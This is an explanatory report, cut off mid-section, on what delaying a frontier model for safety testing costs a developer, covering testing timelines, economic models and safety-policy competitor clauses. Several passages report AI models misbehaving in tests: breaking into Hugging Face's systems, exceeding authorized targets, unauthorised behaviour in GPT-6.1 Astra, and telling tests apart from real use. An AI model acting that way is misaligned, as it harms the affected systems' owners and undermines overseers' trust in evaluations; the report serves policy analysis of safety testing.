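# What it costs an AI developer to delay a frontier model for safety testing

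## What pre-release testing involves and how a delay becomes a cost

Before a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time), its own staff and a few outside groups test the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour. This pre-release testing can take days, weeks or months. When it delays the launch, the developer has a nearly finished product that earns nothing while rivals keep selling theirs.

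Developers still largely choose how long to test their models. The European Union's AI Act has required providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to run adversarial tests since August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). But outside testers mostly depend on developers' permission to see a model before launch. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". A developer's estimate of what a week's delay will cost directly affects how much testing it allows.

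### From training to release

The developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then refines it in further rounds, saving versions called checkpoints along the way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and public release, with different checks for each. Developers usually do the heaviest pre-release testing on late checkpoints, which are close to the model customers will get.

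Some of the tests measure dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the document in which the company reports its tests on the model, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. The organisation SecureBio tested the same model's knowledge of virology. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score on a set of hard laboratory questions as about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. Testers need a model without its protections to find out the worst it can do, so OpenAI supplied several variants. One lacked the separate filters that block dangerous biology requests, another had no biological safeguards at all, and others had the full set that customers would get.

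Testers also attack the safeguards, a practice called red teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

Other tests check how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it, such as whether it misreports its work or ignores a restriction. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

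Outside groups do part of this work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. Some groups run their own tests on early checkpoints. Others review the company's methods, and for one openly released model this review took several weeks. Subject experts try realistic tasks with the model and score how much it helped. The testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they want to publish.

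Fixes and retests follow, as they did in SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, 2026 and sent preliminary findings on October 30. The main finding was that, with the separate filters off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening that DNA suppliers carry out. Earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused all of them. OpenAI delivered updated versions on November 6, and the new variant refused every request with the filters off. SecureBio sent its final report on November 13, and the model went on sale on November 17. The whole cycle, including the fix, took 22 days.

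Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards after testing, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A worrying result does not always stop a launch. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards.

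### How long testing has taken

The best-known account of shrinking test periods comes from the Financial Times, which spoke in April 2025 to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. In Swan's retelling in *Safety Versus Profits*, some testers had less than a week to test the company's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person testing o3 called the haste "reckless". The newspaper's sources attributed the rush to competition with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", according to TechBriefly (2025).

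Some testers of o3 had more time. METR worked on an earlier checkpoint for three weeks, and warned that a more thorough evaluation would probably reveal more. So "months to days" is accurate for some testers of one model, and "months" refers to the longest known test period.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has a fuller list of the testing periods that developers and evaluators have published. Miclchen had an AI model collect them, then spot-checked the results. The table gives a selection and adds SecureBio's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra.

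| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red teamers | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
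| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from access to final report |

There is no clear steady decline in these figures after 2024. They range from a few days to three weeks, depending on the model and the tester. They cover only cases where somebody disclosed a duration, and they exclude the developers' own testing, which probably takes longer and which few outsiders can date.

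Outside testers still complain about time, and some told Axios in July 2026 that they now got far less of it than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They may also get less done in those days, because several testers often share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, and they reach the cap before they can run a large test. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

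Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks. They usually need longer to design new tests, build tools suited to the model, or repeat a test that went wrong. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and most of the periods in the table are shorter than that. A given number of days may also provide less assurance than it once did. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

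### When testing moves the release date

Three weeks of testing do not mean three weeks of delay. While the testers work, other people at the company set prices, prepare servers and write documentation. Selected customers try the model too, as firms such as Shopify and Lovable did with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch*. The model can go out once the slowest of these jobs is complete. If S is the day on which safety testing ends with an acceptable result, and L the day on which everything else is ready, then

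delay = max(0, S − L).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the commercial work takes 20 days and testing runs alongside it. Testing that lasts 15 days doesn't delay the release, and testing that lasts 25 days delays it by five. If the model fails on day 15 and needs 20 days of retraining and 10 days of fresh tests, testing ends on day 45 and the delay is 25 days. Once testing is the last job to finish, each further day of it delays the release by a day. Most long delays probably come from failures rather than from the planned length of the tests.

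How long a failure takes to repair depends on its kind. OpenAI needed about a week to restore the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra was a harder case. OpenAI held that model back in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. A tendency like that presumably comes from training, so a filter added at the end would do little about it.

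Developers can shorten the wait by starting safety testing earlier. For this reason, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk work before the final training run. GPT-4o's red teamers received snapshots of the model while training and safety work were still going on. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups test models during training. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to work inside the company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

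The weakness of early testing is that the model keeps changing. Charnock and colleagues point out that over 20 business days it may change so much that the evaluators' results no longer apply to the released version. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that testing earlier versions was "bad practice"; OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final product. Starting early also doesn't always prevent a delay. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. If that documentation holds up a run, the developer loses time during training, and the launch may slip by the same amount.

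Delay here means how much later a model is released than it would have been without the testing. Outsiders can rarely tell when that would have been, because companies seldom publish their schedules. A schedule that already includes three weeks for testing will show no slip, even if the model could otherwise have been released three weeks earlier. A server shortage or a disappointing score may also hold up a release during the same weeks, and the company may prefer to give safety as the reason. The delay is hard to measure even when the developer announces it, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, but that count starts from the announcement instead of the planned launch, and it ends with a different model, which OpenAI might have released in November anyway.

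A delay can also be partial. In June 2026, OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). During a partial delay like this, the developer still earns some revenue from the few customers who have access.

### How a wait costs money, and what testing saves

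Testing costs the developer money even if it doesn't delay the launch. Staff have to supervise the outside evaluators, and the tests use expensive computing power. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that a single unpublished software flaw, of the kind needed for a demanding cybersecurity test, can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A delay can add to these costs in several ways.

The most direct cost is the revenue that the new model does not earn during the wait. Because the developer's older models continue to sell, the loss is the difference between what the new model would have brought in and what the older ones bring in without it. The developer may lose this money or only receive it later, depending on the model's earning window, the period after release in which it is competitive enough to earn its best margins. If a rival's next model will end that window on a fixed date, each day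 of delay shortens the window by a day. The developer gets much the same revenue later if the whole window moves back with the launch.

A business that needs a better model this month may also sign with a competitor. If it stays there, the developer keeps losing revenue after it releases its own model. This later loss could be far larger than the revenue lost during the delay, or close to nothing, depending on how hard customers find it to switch back.

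Finally, investors may lower their valuation of the company if they read a delay as a sign that the model has problems or that the developer is falling behind. This makes new capital more expensive. Adding the fall in valuation to the lost sales and lost customers would count some of the same losses twice, because a valuation is largely an estimate of future earnings.

Testing also has benefits to weigh against these costs. A developer that finds a fault before launch can fix it while no customer depends on the model. A fault found after launch may lead to an emergency withdrawal, compensation payments, regulatory scrutiny or the loss of cautious buyers. Charnock and colleagues add that independent tests make a company's safety claims more credible to governments and the public, and that more thorough tests also correct false alarms. Correcting false alarms can allow an earlier launch, since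 a developer that overestimates a danger may hold back or restrict a model unnecessarily.

The savings from a delay are harder to count than the losses because they consist of harm that did not happen. Some of them also go to people other than the developer. If a test prevents a cyberattack or helps keep dangerous instructions from people who would misuse them, most of the people it protects are not paying customers. A delay can therefore lose the developer money overall and still be worth its cost to society as a whole.

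## The argument that delay is expensive and the argument that it is cheap

In June 2026, shortly after making Anthropic suspend access to its newly released model, Fable 5, the US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The public argument that followed was partly about what a developer loses by waiting.

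### A narrow window for earning the money back

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that delay is expensive. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June 26 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, he writes that training a frontier model is enormously expensive and that the developer recoups a significant fraction of the cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window", he writes in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted the same day.

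The argument holds only if the period in which a model can earn money ends on a fixed date, however late the launch, and there is some reason to think it does. Nick Patience, an industry analyst, argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, hold down the price of other models even without winning much of the market. In *Edition 15* (2026) of his newsletter, he reports that Meta released its first frontier model in October 2026 and three days later gave away another model with 816 billion parameters. Free models keep improving while a finished commercial model is being tested, so the premium customers will pay for it probably falls before it goes on sale.

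The size of the training bill matters less than Ball's wording suggests. The developer has already spent that money by the time a model is ready, and another week of waiting doesn't add to it. That week could lose less revenue for an expensive model than for a cheap one. The bill does matter for financing, because the developer needs revenue to satisfy investors and pay for the next model. Testing Ball's claim would require figures for the share of the cost recouped and the length of the window, which the passage doesn't give.

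Ball also had an interest in the matter, because he wrote the essay after OpenAI had hired him and before he began work. He announced in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), published on June 18, that he would lead a new team at OpenAI. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) gives his start date as July 6. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he stressed that the views were his own.

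Ball accepts that the catastrophic risks are real, and proposes that independent auditors check each developer against its own published safety framework. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. An open-ended wait is presumably worse than a fixed one of the same average length, because the company can't plan its prices, servers or next launch around it. Ball predicted that the government's approach would break the AI industry within three to six months. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 four days after he published, so the forecast never got a fair test.

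David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was more worried about China. Trump had declared a year earlier that the United States would win a global AI race by favouring innovation, and Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes Sacks as writing that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Sacks is concerned with delay imposed on the whole American industry rather than delay chosen by a single cautious company. A rule that holds back every American developer equally leaves OpenAI no further behind Anthropic, but both lose ground to Chinese developers outside the rule. Axios also reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity, and that use of open Chinese models had surged as customers tried to cut costs.

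Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that developers who delay a release risk losing market share to less cautious rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes this happened to his company. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, and that the decision had "real commercial consequences", which he did not quantify.

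Developers behave as if timing matters. In September 2026, three sources said that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Amodei had recently called for the whole industry to slow down. A few days later, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, according to Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026). This is good evidence that executives believe timing matters, but they could be wrong about how much a few weeks are worth.

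### Qi's release-timing game

Yijiashun Qi of the University of Michigan turned the fear of being second into a mathematical game in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026). Two firms start developing a model at the same moment, and each chooses a time t at which to release it. A firm that releases at t earns

profit = e^(−rt) · v(q(t)) · share.

q(t) is the quality of the model, which rises with development time at a decreasing rate, and v is what customers will pay for that quality. The factor e^(−rt) discounts money that arrives later at rate r. The first firm to release takes a share α of the market, greater than one half, and the second gets 1 − α. If they tie, each gets half.

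In Qi's worked example, v(q) = q and q = 1 − e^(−γt), with γ = 1 and r = 0.1. Quality starts at zero and approaches a ceiling of 1. A firm without a rival waits until the percentage gain in quality from waiting has fallen to the discount rate, which happens at

t = (1/γ) · ln((γ + r)/r) = ln 11 ≈ 2.40.

By then quality is about 0.91, and the discounted value of the whole market is about 0.715.

A rival changes the calculation. A firm can now lead, taking the larger share with a less developed model, or let the other firm lead and release at 2.40, when it no longer has a race to win. Following pays 0.715 · (1 − α). Leading at time t pays α · e^(−0.1t) · (1 − e^(−t)), which is very little at first, because the model is poor, and then rises. The firms race each other down to the time t* at which the two amounts are equal. Solving for t* gives these results:

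| First firm's share (α) | Earliest release (t*) | Quality at that time |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.52 | 1.44 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

If the first firm to release gets 52% of the market and its rival gets 48%, the first release comes 40% earlier than it would from a lone firm, at 1.44 instead of 2.40. This happens because the profit curve is nearly flat around its peak. A lone firm that released at 1.44 would lose less than 8% of its profit, and a firm with a rival will give up that much to get the larger share.

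The times in the example have no natural unit. If one unit is a year, then the discount rate is 10% a year and a lone firm releases almost two and a half years after it starts development. The example therefore can't give the cost of a three-week test, but it shows how a modest reward for being first could make firms rush a lot.

Qi then calculates the release date that would be best for society, assuming that a less developed model does more harm. When harm equals (1 − q)² and has a weight of one, that date is 2.64, only slightly later than the date a lone firm would choose purely out of self-interest. In this example, nearly all of the rush comes from rivalry rather than from the firms' indifference to harm.

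### Problems with the game

Qi's conclusion depends on α, whose value he assumes. He justifies it by citing switching costs, brand recognition and developers who have built their products around one supplier, but he doesn't estimate how large any of these are. He also cites episodes such as Sam Altman's declaration of a "Code Red" inside OpenAI in December 2025, after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on important benchmarks. Altman clearly took the threat seriously, but Google had entered the market later and overtaken the leader on those benchmarks, whereas in Qi's game the order of release permanently fixes the firms' shares.

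Qi's conclusion that more competitors mean earlier releases depends on the same assumption. He keeps the leader's share at α however many firms join, and the others divide the rest. With α = 0.6, adding a third firm moves the first release forward from 0.72 to 0.28, but it also raises the leader's share from 1.5 to 3 times each rival's. If the leader's share stayed at 1.5 times each rival's, adding the third firm would not change the date.

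Market share in the game also depends only on who launches first. With α = 0.6, the first firm gets 60% of the market and the second gets 40%, whether it launches a day later or a year later. A firm that has lost the race does better to wait until 2.40, because its model is still improving. Under this rule, three more weeks of testing would cost a developer a great deal if a rival launched in that time and almost nothing otherwise. In a real market, a longer gap between launches presumably loses the second firm more customers.

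Another difficulty is that Qi's equilibrium, in which both firms release at t*, isn't stable, because either firm could earn more by waiting. With α = 0.6 again, if both firms release at 0.72, they split the market and earn about 0.238 each. If one of them waits until 2.40, it earns 40% of 0.715, or 0.286, which is a fifth more. Qi's appendix mentions that the firms randomise to deal with ties, but the rest of the paper treats them as releasing together, and cites clusters of launches, such as the four frontier models that came out between November 12 and 24, 2025, as confirmation.

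In the stable outcome, one firm releases at 0.72 and the other at 2.40. Both earn 0.286, because the later firm's much better product makes up for its smaller market share. The game is therefore poor evidence that waiting is expensive.

Qi finds that mandatory waiting periods backfire. If a regulator makes each firm wait a fixed time between declaring a model finished and releasing it, and the firm can't improve the model in the meantime, Qi concludes that firms will declare their models finished earlier by the same amount of time. They will therefore release worse models on the same date as they would have without the rule.

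This conclusion assumes that a model's quality is frozen during the review, as Qi acknowledges. If developers can keep working, the wait produces a later and better release. OpenAI kept working while SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and supplied corrected versions partway through. Even with a freeze, the conclusion doesn't seem to follow. The waiting period multiplies the leader's profit and the follower's profit by the same factor, e^(−rΔ), so the factor cancels when a firm compares the two. Qi cancels it in the appendix, but then gives t* − Δ as the answer where the algebra gives t*. With t*, firms would declare their models finished when they would otherwise have released them, and customers would get the same quality Δ later. With r = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5, this would cost each firm about 5% of its profit.

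Qi's game makes waiting look too attractive because it assumes that extra time always gives customers a better product and that a better product is always safer. Frontier models don't fit this assumption well. GPT-6.2 Astra far outscored human experts on virology questions, and that ability makes it both more useful to a biologist and more dangerous without safeguards. A week spent restoring refusals to dangerous requests may add nothing that ordinary customers would pay for, so a delay for safety can cost more than the game implies.

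The game also leaves out the earning window, because each firm releases one model, collects its profit and never faces a successor. Ball's argument is about successors, so Qi's results are not evidence for or against it.

### The case that waiting is cheap

Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that the industry had been on a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging." If the best model changes every few weeks, a developer that delays a launch doesn't stay behind for long. One that launches three weeks late spends those weeks with an older product and then has the newest model on the market.

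Levie was commenting on the government's restrictions, not arguing for patience. He considered the restrictions one of the most important changes in AI in four years, and he credited competitive pressure with much of the field's progress. Leapfrogging also closes the window in Ball's argument. Both arguments can rely on it because they rest on different assumptions about customers. If customers move easily to whichever model is best, a late developer loses about as many weeks of extra revenue as it waits, and then gets its customers back. If customers tend to stay where they are, the new ones who sign elsewhere during the delay may be gone for years. But the developer's existing customers are also less likely to leave, which protects a large incumbent much more than a newcomer.

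Short delays may do less harm than long ones for another reason. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz describes the first few weeks of a government review as mostly "free", because other launch work needs that time anyway. He thinks delays of several months would start to damage America's competitive position. He estimates that American developers are roughly nine months ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-month review would leave them seven months ahead, which he thinks is still enough.

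Mowshowitz also points out that holding back a release doesn't slow the research behind it. OpenAI could keep work on its next model on schedule while GPT-5.6 waited for approval, so the damage wouldn't accumulate from one model to the next. This is a good answer to Sacks on technical progress but a weaker one to Ball, because the delayed model has less time to earn money if its successor still arrives on time.

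A delay earlier in the process could do more harm, because it also holds up research. In November 2026, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next frontier model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and its work on alignment, which means getting models to behave as intended (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). It also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to other projects, including alignment (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company had been weighing a launch to answer OpenAI in September, but by the end of November it was willing to give up six weeks. Its current models stayed on sale throughout, and nobody will know for months whether the delay will make the next one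 reach customers later.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, discussed both arguments in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They expect responsible development to cost money, and doubt that a company will always recover it through higher sales or fewer lawsuits. The company has to pay for testing and research, accept limits on what its product can do, and sometimes give up a profitable product. It may also lose a first-mover advantage. An early entrant can protect its lead with patents and secrets, make it hard for users to leave, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before others do.

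But Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage of being first may be weak in AI, or may not exist. A later entrant can benefit from the leader's research without paying for it, knows more about what customers want and what regulators will demand, and may find it easier to adapt. They cite business research suggesting that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. If that is true of AI, companies gain less from speed and have less reason to cut back on safety to achieve it. Askell and colleagues present their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

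How much a developer benefits from releasing later depends on how long safety testing takes. In three weeks, it can see a rival's prices and learn how attackers got past the rival's safeguards, but it can't absorb the rival's research and build it into a model that is already finished. The benefits are greater for a company that is a year behind than for one that is a few weeks late.

Askell and colleagues also distinguish a race with a finish line from one in which companies compete indefinitely to stay ahead. In the second kind, a leader far ahead of its nearest rival has less reason to trade safety for speed than close competitors do. Leapfrogging suggests a close race of the second kind, so each developer may feel strong pressure to hurry even if losing any one round does it little harm.

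The remaining argument is that careful testing pays for itself through customers. A bank that uses a model to answer its clients has to deal with the model's mistakes, so it has good reason to pay more for one that makes fewer. Askell and colleagues explain that, in theory, buyers who know how safe a product is will avoid unsafe versions or pay less for them, and companies that sell unsafe versions will face lawsuits, regulatory action and damage to their reputation. But they add that buyers of AI usually can't judge its safety, and that companies tend to neglect harm to people who aren't customers. The bank will notice if a model gets account balances wrong, but it has much less reason to care whether the model would help somebody evade DNA screening, the kind of danger that much pre-release testing looks for.

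A serious fault can still become expensive when a government steps in, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. The US government restricted it soon afterwards because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity, and Anthropic restored it worldwide on July 1, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The company lost up to three weeks of sales just after release, when, according to Ball, sales are worth most. If a few more days of testing would have caught the jailbreak, the delay would have cost much less than the restriction. But nobody has shown that more testing would have caught it, and a developer can't assume that the government will react this strongly to every flaw.

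### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about measurable facts, such as whether the people and businesses who choose a model early stay with it once a better one appears. In Qi's game, α represents this, and the example shows how much depends on whether α is 0.52 or 0.6.

The cost of a delay also depends on how long the model earns revenue. If revenue arrives evenly, a one-week delay loses about 8% of it for a model that would have earned for 12 weeks, and about 2% for one that would have earned for a year. The loss is larger if the early weeks bring in the most.

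The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the government's restrictions were "hugely bearish", meaning that investors might value AI developers less if officials could hold up their best products. He was talking about delays that companies don't control, and investors may react differently to a delay that a company chooses and explains.

Finally, the cost of delay depends on whether rivals wait too. In Qi's game with α = 0.6, each firm earns 0.286 when they race. If both waited until 2.40 and split the market, each would earn 0.358, a quarter more. But a firm that expects its rival to wait until 2.40 can earn even more by releasing just before then.

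## The argument that the cost depends on whether rivals wait too

Holding back a model for three weeks can cost a developer far more if its rivals carry on than if they have to wait too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would bring in the same extra revenue every week for 12 weeks, until a rival's next release ends it. If the developer waits three weeks and the rival doesn't, the developer loses three of those weeks, or a quarter of the revenue. If both wait three weeks, the developer still collects all the revenue, but three weeks late, which at an interest rate of 10% a year costs it about 0.6%.

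A developer that delays alone may also lose impatient customers to rivals. If its rivals delay too, none of them has a newer model to offer, so most buyers keep what they have or put off the purchase. Even then, the delay costs the developer money, because it still has to pay its staff and some customers may drop their plans altogether.

A government-imposed delay doesn't necessarily affect all developers equally. The American restrictions of June 2026 applied to particular models, so each was closer to a delay by one developer alone. A ban on all launches in a given month would delay a developer with a finished model but not one that needed another month anyway. A fixed wait for every model, counted from the day it is finished, comes closest to a common delay, because it leaves the order of launches and the gaps between them unchanged.

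### Competitor clauses in safety policies

In 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

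Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument concerns safety rather than revenue, but it comes from the same fear of falling behind. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

The old promise was less firm than it looked. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards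 and weaken them if its rivals didn't keep up, but that for future models it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix on competitors with two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

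If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model has already contained the risk, Anthropic promises to delay until its own protection is at least as good. If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment".

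Anthropic has therefore promised to wait where it would lose relatively little by doing so. A company with a large lead can lose some of it and still be ahead, and a company whose rivals have all met a standard takes on a burden that they have already accepted. Anthropic has not promised to wait in the case where it would lose the most, when close rivals with weaker safeguards go ahead, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

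Some policies also let a company relax its safeguards after a rival's riskier release. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found explicit or implied comparisons with competitors' models in at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would announce the change, stay more protective than that developer, and go ahead only if the overall risk didn't rise meaningfully.

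Such clauses limit the cost of a lone delay, because a developer can stop waiting once a rival has released something similar with less protection. They also make a shared delay fragile. Williams and colleagues warn that one defector could lead many companies to lower their safeguards at once. A company may also misjudge a rival whose safeguards it can't fully see. Even if it judges correctly, harms such as bad health advice grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. None of the companies gives competitive disadvantage as its reason for the clause, though Williams and colleagues think it may be one.

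### Gan's model of three racing developers

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has quantified the difference between slowing down alone and slowing down together. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three developers start with an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and try to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. More capability research gets a developer there sooner but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three companies.

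A developer that gets there has a company worth B, and may also win a prize Π for leading the market. It chooses its research share to maximise

payoff = (probability of no catastrophe) · e^(−rT) · (Π · p + B).

T is the month the developer arrives, r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and p is the developer's chance of winning the prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much arriving early matters. With Gan's value of 0.075, a developer a year ahead has 2.5 times its rival's odds.

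The formula gives the cost of a month's delay, before counting any change in risk. If all three developers arrive a month later, their chances of winning the prize stay the same, and each loses about 0.25% of its value because the money comes later. A developer that arrives a month late on its own also loses some of its chance of the prize. This costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of developers and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which Gan sets at one half. With three developers and κ at 0.075, that is 0.075 · 2 · 0.5 / 3 = 2.5%. Delaying alone for a month therefore costs a developer 2.75% in total, 11 times as much as when all three delay.

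Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but a developer that slows down alone gets only a third of the reduction that all three would achieve together. It will therefore accept another month only if a month's delay by all three would lower the cumulative hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a rule that applies to all three, a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Months needed | Probability of catastrophe |
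|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One slows down, two respond | 0.06% and 35% | 69 and about 20 | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

When one developer slows down as much as the unlimited common rule would require, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. The careful developer arrives about four years after the others, and by Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%.

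These numbers depend heavily on the inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% research share is an assumption, and Gan chose κ to make racing developers pick that share. Nobody has measured the weight of competition in the model. If the probability of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, and Gan fits κ again, a lone month costs about 0.6%, which is a little over twice the cost of a common month instead of 11 times. A lone delay costs more in both cases, but the model can't establish how much more.

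Gan's model is also about the speed of research, not release dates. Testing a finished AI model needn't delay work on its successor, so its developer may not fall behind in Gan's terms. The developer does lose sales, but the payoff in Gan's model doesn't include revenue from customers.

### How rivals respond when one company slows down

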